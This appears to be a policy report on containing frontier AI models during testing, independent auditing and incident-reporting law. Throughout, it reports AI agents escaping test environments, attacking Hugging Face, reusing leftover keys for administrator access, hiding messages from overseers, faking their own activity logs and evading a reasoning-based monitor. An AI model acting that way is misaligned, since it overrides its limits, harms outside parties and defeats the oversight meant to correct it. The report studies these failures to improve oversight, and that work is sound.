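Someone other than the builder should check the test environment's configuration. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, and each could have found the error by checking the other's work. Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review contained the attacks it reported in July. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 4 per cent chance of seeing one.

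The controls must also fail independently. Suppose a network filter and a firewall each fail in 1 per cent of tests. Both will fail in 1 test in 10,000 if the failures are unrelated, but this can rise to as many as 1 in 100 if one stolen administrator password disables both. OpenAI's new design has separate network controls around each test environment and around the wider cluster, and a model cannot change its own network boundary.

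Monitoring has to be fast enough to prevent harm. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a large improvement on July, and OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But 15 systems ran the malicious Python package in the roughly one hour it was online. A monitor has to block actions of that kind before a person reviews them.

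Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tried a new one on the Claude Mythos 5 transcript, it raised no alarm because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour reliably. A simple alarm on any connection to an outside address would also have worked, because it does not depend on the model's reasoning. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers locked down their systems quickly after the summer, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do.

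A stop procedure needs a working shutdown mechanism and someone with clear authority to use it. OpenAI's staff had grounds to stop the test on June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but decided not to. A rule could require an automatic stop after certain events, such as any unapproved connection, and a senior person's approval to restart. It should also require drills. OpenAI had reported all work with the research model's family shut down by July 23, but then found another version still running on July 29.

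Clear instructions to the model help, but they can't replace containment measures. None of Anthropic's prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in reruns that hinted it lacked authorization. In a simulated version of its incident, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions in about 80 per cent of trials, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. Better training reduced the problem, but that failure rate is still too high for a containment rule to rely on the model's behaviour.

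### Controls on internal deployment

Several proposals in Congress put their main check just before release, which would have been too late to prevent these incidents. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that it regularly runs before release.

Internal models can also be more dangerous than the public versions, because they often run without the same protections. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran its test models with the software and instructions from a commercial coding product, and their rate of attacks on systems outside the test fell by more than 99 per cent. OpenAI had also monitored research work less closely than its internal coding agents, whose reasoning it had been checking for some time. It is now extending those checks to training and testing.

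A standard could assign a provisional level as soon as a developer gives a model tools, even if training is unfinished, because a gap in containment during training can affect how the model behaves after the developer closes the gap. At OpenAI, a research model had trained during the weeks when agents could leave notes and reach the internet. After OpenAI closed the first message board, agents running that model worked out a new way to build one.

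The developer would also need to keep an up-to-date record of every copy of the model, who may use it and for what, and to remove any keys that agents leave behind. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI eventually moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, removed the other copies and halted work on models derived from it. A rule could require the same steps after any serious escape, until the developer shows that it has closed the route.

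Developers constantly run models internally for research, so requiring an outside check before every experiment would stall that work. An outside reviewer could instead approve a type of environment, such as a coding system with no internet access, and the developer could then run any number of experiments in it. The developer would need new approval only to change the environment or to use a model at a higher safety level.

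### The October 2026 practices

On October 16, 2026, the US government published its most detailed advice on containing models under test, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI. NIST wrote the document with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

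Much of the advice matches what the summer's incidents suggest. Developers should give agents only the access they need, send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and test their controls before relying on them. They should assume agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They should also build ways to cut off an agent quickly, hold drills, work with independent auditors, and verify containment before resuming after an incident. Johnson notes that the agencies also warn against relying only on other AI systems to monitor a model, and want executives involved in decisions to pause or restart.

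The agencies define a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the limits set by its operator. The definition doesn't require harm to an outsider, so it would cover the agents' first connections to the internet in May and their takeover of the package service in June. It excludes actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking, which the agencies treat as instructed. This distinction matters little for containment, because a boundary has to hold whoever gave the instruction.

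The practices have three main gaps as a basis for a safety level standard. They do not vary with the capability of the model, they lack a common scale of incident severity, which the agencies leave for future work, and they recommend single-use machines and a strict list of approved network destinations only "where possible". A developer that finds these two measures inconvenient can leave them out and still follow the advice. A level standard could require both measures for the most capable models and keep the exception for the rest.

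Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims exposed. The agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and to set up channels for outsiders to report problems. But an organisation can't report an attack it doesn't know about, and two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases didn't know they had been attacked.

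The practices are also voluntary. The British House of Commons committee wants containment that a public body can enforce, and the 2026 record supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to isolate their tests, though they intended to and had strong commercial reasons to avoid a scandal. A legal duty could have required OpenAI to stop in June and Anthropic to check its partner's connection before the first run, though it would not have revealed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service.

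### Realism and defensive work

The main objection to full isolation is that it makes tests less informative. Many important tasks, such as research or office work, involve the live web, and a sealed copy of a few websites is a poor imitation. Models can also often tell when they are being tested, which may change their behaviour. Anthropic ran into this problem when it recreated the Claude Mythos 5 incident for its newer models. The models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for the real world.

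Isolation makes tests less realistic, but live access creates its own problems. Anthropic points out that tests often contain realistic details, so a realistic target does not prove to a model that it has left the test. If the environment is partly connected, a mistake can harm people who never agreed to take part. Testers can recover some realism with saved copies of web pages, working replicas of common services and fictional companies with plausible histories. OpenAI now runs its high-risk tests against saved internet content and allows live access for other work only case by case.

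Isolation could also slow defensive security work. Developers use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and defenders use the abilities being tested to find flaws in their own software before criminals do. OpenAI expects attackers to adopt groups of agents like the ones in its report, so delaying defenders could be harmful.

Poor containment caused the longest delays in 2026. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests in July, and OpenAI shut down the research model and the test it was taking. Both companies would have lost less time by spending a few days checking the environments first. Agents can also make useful discoveries in isolation. The agents found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service while still inside the boundary, and OpenAI could report those flaws to the manufacturer without anyone attacking Hugging Face.

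Some defensive work needs live systems, such as having a model test a company's actual network. The company can give permission for that, whereas Hugging Face never gave permission. A standard could allow live access if the tester shows that they could not answer the question using a closed copy and the owner of every target agrees in writing. The network itself would have to block every other destination, and a person with the power to stop the test would have to watch it throughout.

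## Independent audit and government examiners

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly believed that their test environments were cut off from the internet. A regulator that relied on the companies' descriptions of their containment would have made the same mistake. Several proposals would therefore have private auditors or government examiners inspect the models and the systems around them.

An auditor has to find out whether the developer put the model at the right level, whether the safeguards for that level exist, and whether they work. The auditor checks the level by repeating some of the developer's tests and reading the training records. The auditor then has to look for each safeguard on every system where the model runs. Anthropic had bioweapon classifiers, but for 11 months they did not run on the platforms its contractors used. A harmful test prompt sent from a contractor's account would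 probably have revealed this within minutes. The auditor also has to attack each safeguard to see whether it works. Agents got out of OpenAI's test environment even though it blocked direct internet access as its designers intended.

### How an audit proceeds

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier AI Auditing* how such audits could work, drawing on practice in finance, aviation, food safety and computer security. They want auditors to see confidential information, because many details that matter for safety are secret for good reasons and require expertise to interpret.

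The auditor and the developer agree on the scope of an audit in a contract. If the scope is narrow, the report can be accurate and still give a false picture of the company. The public model may be well protected while a more dangerous internal version is not. The developer may have changed a filter or added a tool since the audit. Two components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and a company with a secure public interface may guard its model weights poorly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Auditors should also be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

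The auditor then needs access to models, staff and records. The models should include versions without safeguards, so that the auditor can see the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed. The records include incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting minutes and accounts of how the company used its computing power. Interviews help establish whether staff follow the written procedures. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

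Auditors should choose their own tests and write down the questions and the criteria for success before they see any results. The developer must not see the test material or train on it. The auditors also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use.

The developer can correct factual errors in the draft findings and supply missing evidence, and the auditor keeps a record of the developer's objections. The final report gives the audit's scope and any exclusions, the conclusions and the reasons for them, and recommendations. A developer can often fix a problem before publication, which keeps attackers from learning about an open weakness. The report should still describe the original problem, because otherwise nobody could distinguish a careful company from one that fixes problems only when audited.

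The company's board, its senior executives and sometimes regulators receive the full report. The public gets a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. Under a safety level standard, the regulator would always need the full report, because a summary doesn't give enough evidence to confirm a model's level.

Audit conclusions can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and that the conclusion lapse when those conditions change. Auditors might review a company's management once or twice a year and its models after each major release or serious incident, while software monitors the settings continuously.

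### AI Assurance Levels

The same paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit deserves, from a superficial audit at AAL-1 to an exhaustive one at AAL-4. They are separate from safety levels, which grade a model's hazard, so even a very dangerous model can have an audit at AAL-1.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
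| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its normal interface, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the internal workings of key systems; samples of training logs; computing records; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
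| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | All models, training data and relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection; unknown flaws in established cryptography |

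Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already feasible and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They were uncertain about the upper levels, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They designed AAL-4 for cases where even a hostile party must be able to trust the result, such as an agreement between rival states.

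Their rough cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and several million dollars a year for the upper levels. California's threshold for a large developer is $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that, so cost is a weak argument against AAL-2 for the companies these laws cover.

The gap in Anthropic's classifiers shows what the more expensive audits can catch. An AAL-1 auditor testing Claude through its public interface would have found the classifiers working. An AAL-2 auditor might have found the gap, but only if it had chosen to sample the contractor platforms. An AAL-3 auditor can inspect every system and monitors continuously, so it would have had a good chance of noticing that the platforms produced no classifier logs.

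A safety level standard could link the two scales by requiring more thorough audits for more hazardous models. It could require AAL-1 at the lowest regulated level and AAL-2 above that, then move the top level to AAL-3 once auditors have shown they can perform AAL-3 audits. If a law required AAL-3 today, auditors would probably do AAL-2 audits and label them AAL-3.

### What outside testers have found

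Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Other outside organizations also found problems in 2026. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR's independent investigation of Anthropic's escapes also led the company to the January incident that its own search had missed. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents on its servers before OpenAI did.

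These cases show that outsiders find things developers overlook, even when the developer has more information and more staff. They don't show how much outsiders still miss, and they come only from companies that cooperated. There are no such findings for developers that gave outsiders no access, but that isn't evidence either way about whether their models are safe.

Outside testers have often had too little time or too little access. In 2025, METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 model than it had had for earlier models, and it lacked sufficient access to data and to the model's internal reasoning. According to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, METR wrote that these limits kept it from judging the model's abilities reliably. OpenAI afterwards said it was considering how to give testers more data. METR could object publicly but had no power to make OpenAI delay the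 release.

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that most outside testers had no more access than ordinary users. Companies often updated their systems without giving testers a chance to reassess them. Some system cards did not name the outside testers, so readers could not ask them what access they had been given. A law could set a minimum testing period and require the auditor to list every request for access that the developer refused.

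### What the law requires in late 2026

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Starting January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire a third-party auditor every year to assess its compliance and internal controls. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor must explain each departure from the law and have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it.

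Lawyers describe the scope of this audit differently. Levi and colleagues write that it covers the developer's obligations under the act in general. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), it covers only the section on the developer's safety framework. If the narrower reading is right, an auditor would not have to check whether the developer had reported all its incidents, one of the things an outsider most needs to check.

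The auditor largely checks whether a developer follows a framework that the developer wrote itself, including the thresholds for dangerous abilities. A developer that sets lenient thresholds could therefore pass every year. A safety level standard would fill this gap by letting the auditor measure every developer against the same public requirements.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit (Cooley, 2026). SB 53 requires large developers to disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer can comply by disclosing that none did.

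California's governor signed the state's two auditing bills on September 9, 2026. Assembly Bill 1405 sets standards of independence, transparency and integrity for auditors on the new state register, according to CIO Dive. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes Senate Bill 813, the law on verification organisations, as voluntary and gives January 1 as its starting date. California will therefore have approved auditors that frontier developers don't have to hire, while Illinois requires audits but has no list of approved auditors, so neither state has a complete system.

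The European Union relies on its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can voluntarily use to show compliance with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to testing the models themselves. They may skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it removes the outside check in cases where a shortage of experts already makes mistakes more likely. Brundage and colleagues judged that the code fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems, and that the California and New York laws cover them only in part.

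### Four ways to organise the checks

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | The developer | The developer | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Licensed verification body | The developer | The developer, from bodies the government has approved | The draft Great American AI Act |
| Government testing institute | Taxpayers | The government | The UK's AI Security Institute; CAISI in the United States |
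| Embedded federal examiners | Not stated | The government | *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* |

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with new kinds of model, and that private audits avoid concentrating power over AI in one institution. An auditor that works for several companies can also compare them and pass on good practices. Several of the group work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, which would gain business from such a market. Their argument about government capacity is still good, and the staffing figures below support it.

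Illinois has gone furthest with private auditors, but it has not decided who qualifies. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column in CPA Practice Advisor, points out that the law provides for no licence, register or disciplinary board. Few people have both an accountant's knowledge of auditing and an AI researcher's knowledge of the models. The state could use the 18 months or so between the law's signing and the first audits to write a professional standard.

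Licensing is the usual answer to this problem. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft by two members of Congress, would have the federal government license and oversee verification organisations, which large developers would hire. California will qualify and designate such bodies under SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. A California Assembly committee called them "effectively super-auditors" because they could assess whether a system does more than the legal minimum. Virginia has told its officials to study the idea. Licensing lets the government revoke a bad auditor's licence, but developers are still the auditors' clients.

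Government institutes have no client to please. Their main weakness is that they can test only what developers choose to show them unless they have a legal right of access, which the British institute lacks. They also tend to test models rather than companies, so they would be unlikely to discover that a contractor's platform was missing a filter.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes stationing federal examiners permanently at AI companies. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while developers build the models. The design follows the supervision of operating nuclear power plants, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors, and of the largest banks, where regulators keep permanent teams.

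Examiners based permanently at a company are better suited to incidents like those of 2026 than auditors who visit once a year. OpenAI let a test continue after an alarm in June, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach. An annual auditor would have read about the alarm months later, while an examiner in the building could have questioned the decision the same day.

Examiners working inside a company also need the authority to make it fix the problems they find. Federal Reserve supervisors, for example, had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but they did not make the bank fix them in time. The framework expects examiners to identify and address risks, but it does not specify whether they could stop a test or a training run. Examiners who spend years with one company may also come to share its view of the risks. Regular rotation between companies would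 help, although each new examiner would need time to learn the systems.

The examiners would deal only with national security, so a government that chose this design would still need auditors for other harms, such as chatbots encouraging self-harm.

### Who pays and who chooses

An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee does not depend on the result, because the auditor may lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Enron and the German payments company Wirecard both collapsed after fraud that their auditors had failed to stop. Brundage and colleagues cite them as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. They also mention the 737 MAX, where Boeing had too much freedom to certify its own work.

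The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees is a common warning sign. There are about five frontier developers in the world, and if a firm audited five clients for equal fees, each would provide 20 per cent. The firm would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15 per cent and ten to get down to 10 per cent. A specialist firm could therefore meet these limits only by also working for other kinds of company.

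Another difficulty is that many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. The paper would bar lead auditors from holding direct stakes in a company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Recent employees could still work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. A larger profession could adopt stricter rules, but for now they might leave nobody to do the work.

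At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. A legislature could adapt a mechanism from Illinois, where the emergency management agency can charge large developers a proportionate share of the cost of running the act. A regulator could collect the cost of audits the same way, choose each company's auditor and change it every few years. Developers would still bear the cost but could no longer reward a friendly auditor.

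Someone also has to check the auditors. The paper proposes a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The new body could repeat a sample of audits with the same access the original auditors had, and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. As a non-profit outside the civil service, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

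### Secrecy

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outside auditors access to model weights and security plans. Each auditor with access is another possible source of leaks, and one who works for two competitors could carry secrets between them. Auditors can reduce these risks by working on the company's premises or on monitored computers. Software can also allow a model to be tested without the auditor seeing its weights or the developer seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

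Illinois lets the developer decide what to redact from the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security before sending it to the state. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full report, though the developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

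Companies can reasonably redact descriptions of security flaws from public audit reports, but they have much less reason to withhold them from the attorney general who enforces the law. They could also use redactions to hide embarrassing findings. A safety level standard should give the regulator the complete report and let it overrule redactions in the public version.

Fear of lawsuits may also affect what auditors write. Cooley warns companies that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and litigation, and advises them to consider legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. If developers therefore route their audits through lawyers, regulators may receive reports without the most useful parts. The law could prevent this by specifying findings that companies can never withhold from the regulator.

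### Enough people to do the work

In September 2026, Korean media compared the number of staff that governments have for AI safety testing. The headline of 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) gives the totals as 200 people in the United Kingdom, 34 in the United States and 6 in South Korea. According to 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science committee, obtained the Korean figures from the science ministry and the country's AI Safety Institute. Lee's office supplied most of the foreign figures. Lee wants the institute to have legal independence and control of its own budget and hiring.

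The British total covers everyone at the AI Security Institute, while the Korean total covers only technical evaluators and leaves out the evaluation office's seventh member, who works on law.

| Country | Staff | Who is counted | Planned | Budget in won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About 200 | All staff, of whom more than 100 are technical | Not given | About 121.6 billion |
| United States | 34 | Related staff, not defined further | 80 | About 23.2 billion |
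| Japan | 31 | Related staff, not defined further | 60 this year, about 200 in the long term | More than 80 billion, after a supplementary budget |
| South Korea | 6 | Technical evaluators only | Not given | 8.9 billion |

On the headline figures, Britain has 33 times as many staff as South Korea, or about 17 times as many if only technical staff are counted. The budgets differ by a factor of about 14.

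Testers also need computers. The Korean institute has five servers with AI chips, two of which it rents. Lee's office doubts this is enough to test the largest models properly, or models without safeguards. The British institute has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion, according to 김.

Suppose five developers each release six important models a year, and an AAL-1 audit takes three people four weeks. The 30 audits would need 360 person-weeks, or about eight people each working 45 weeks a year. If an AAL-2 audit takes eight people 13 weeks, auditing the same 30 models would need 3,120 person-weeks, or about 69 people. The team sizes are guesses, but they suggest that the American staff of 34 could manage AAL-1 audits and would fall far short at AAL-2. Even the planned staff of 80 would have little time for other work, such as CAISI's July tests of GLM-5.2, a Chinese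 model.

Embedding examiners in companies would require additional staff. Ten at each of five companies would make 50, more than the whole American staff in September. The government could start with small teams at the two or three companies with the most capable models and use licensed private auditors for the rest. It would then need to hire experts quickly, while competing for them with the companies it supervises.

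## Reporting escapes and other incidents

Auditors and examiners can't watch everything, so a regulator depends on developers to report what goes wrong. In 2026 developers mostly did so by choice. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, notes that the public learned of the escapes from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that agents had attacked and the developers themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Some cases took longer to come out. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Reuters had linked OpenAI to an undisclosed May case in which agents hijacked a German website.

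A reporting rule has to specify which events count, who must report them, to which office, how quickly and in how much detail. It also needs someone to investigate and a way for other people to learn the result. The choice of events matters most, because the other parts apply only to events that count.

It also makes a large difference when the deadline starts. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the dates for the false homicide report that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police. The model sent it in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the company contacted the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, but a deadline that runs from discovery would have covered only the last few days of it. Without a separate duty to monitor, a developer that monitors less carefully would also have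 fewer incidents to report.

### The rules in California, New York and the European Union

Reporting duties for general-purpose AI are new. In July 2025 only China and the European Union had them, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California approved SB 53 two months later. The state rules in the table come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act. The information on the European Code of Practice comes mainly from the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

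| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | "Critical safety incident", of four kinds | The same four kinds | "Serious incident", defined by the harm it leads to |
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| To whom | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
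| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a finding or a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay" in the act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on severity |
| Contents | Date, reason the event qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same | Timeline, harm, affected parties, chain of events, the model's role, corrective action, root cause |
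| Follow-up | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Investigation | The office reviews reports | The office reviews reports | No compulsory independent investigation |
| Who learns the result | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 | No routine sharing of lessons with other developers |

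Both states also require developers to notify the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For other incidents, New York's governor had proposed California's 15-day deadline, but legislators negotiated a shorter one, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). They also secured a "reasonable belief" standard, which requires developers to report once the facts make an incident likely. In California, the clock doesn't start until the developer is sure that an incident has occurred, so it can investigate first.

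Under the European code, a developer has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that a reasonable suspicion is enough to start the two-day deadline. Companies that sign the code must also check news reports, research and incident databases for signs of problems with their models, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them.

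The state reports contain very little. OpenAI could have met California's requirements by describing the Hugging Face breach in one paragraph and ticking the box for internal use. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what else a government would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long the developer took to notice, and whether there were earlier warnings. OpenAI had earlier warnings in May and June, but the state form has no question about them.

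Other people learn even less. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that reporting an incident to the state does not mean telling the public. If a developer reports an incident to New York in January 2027, the first public record of it could be an anonymised figure published a year later.

### Four kinds of incident and one that needs no injury

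California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to Arnold and Llerena. The definition covers four types of incident, and the breach of Hugging Face falls outside at least three of them.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them | Death or bodily injury | No injury |
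| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Far below this |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the event must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

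California's "death or bodily injury" condition excludes most of the events a regulator would want to hear about early. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell the state until someone was hurt. By contrast, a laboratory must report the theft of a select agent immediately.

An incident must pass three tests to fall under the branch on deception. First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena considered this uncertain in July because there was no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide anything. The evidence is now much stronger. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the breach and reported in late August that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their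 own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This excludes only tests meant to bring out the deception itself, though KQED took it to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack a practice target, so Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this requirement.

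The hardest test is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could say that a break-in at one company, with no injuries and limited losses, falls far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A regulator could reply that the law's list of catastrophic risks includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and that the agents did both. The law does not define how much the risk must increase, so either reading is defensible.

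California interpreted the definition narrowly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The office later added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. METR's report on the falsified logs came out about two weeks after Snow spoke, so the state had judged whether it was entitled to a report without the facts a good report would have contained. Arnold and Llerena identify this circularity as a basic fault in the definition.

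New York's law would probably have led to the same result because it uses the same words. It sets a faster deadline, but for an equally narrow set of events. Neither state requires a report about a model trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, whatever the model does.

### The same breach under EU law

OpenAI notified the European authorities. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the act made this breach reportable but may not apply to future incidents.

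The outcome probably differs because of the kind and amount of harm the definition requires. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition has no billion-dollar minimum for property damage. Hugging Face lost credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, which a lawyer could plausibly call serious harm to property. The code's deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach fits the event even better.

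"Serious" is still open to interpretation, and DLA Piper notes that companies have complained about how vague such terms are. The EU's definition probably didn't cover the events of May, when agents reached the internet through the package service, because there is no sign that these first connections damaged anyone's property. The EU requires some damage before a developer must report, though much less than California does.

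OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20. If all the reporting deadlines had run from that day, New York's would have expired on July 23, the EU's five-day limit on July 25 and California's on August 4. The agents had carried out the break-in between July 11 and 13, so even a report filed on July 20 would have come a week too late for Hugging Face.

OpenAI's staff found around July 4 that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. If a rule had required OpenAI to report escapes within 72 hours of discovering them, a regulator would have received a notice by about July 7, the day OpenAI resumed testing and four days before the break-in. The notice would have helped only if someone with the power to stop the tests had read it promptly.

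The EU rules also leave the investigation largely to the developer. GovAI points out that they do not require an independent outside investigation or require the developer to share what it learned. OpenAI did let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but it limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. They could explain what the agents did, but not why OpenAI kept running the tests despite two months of warnings.

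### The White House demand

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

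The demand has no legal force of its own. Hoefer mentions no statute behind it, and the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The practices that NIST and two other agencies published the day after Michael's appointment are also voluntary. Developers still have practical reasons to comply, since the federal government buys AI and can investigate companies under other laws.

The demand is also incomplete as a reporting rule. "Immediately" could mean an hour after the first alarm or a day after the company's lawyers have finished their review, and a developer would have to guess which incidents to report. The agencies' voluntary practices come closer to defining what should trigger a report. Under their definition, an event can be a control incident even if it harms no one outside the developer. They also define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk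 of a control incident without becoming one, and they set up channels through which developers can share information about both incidents and near misses.

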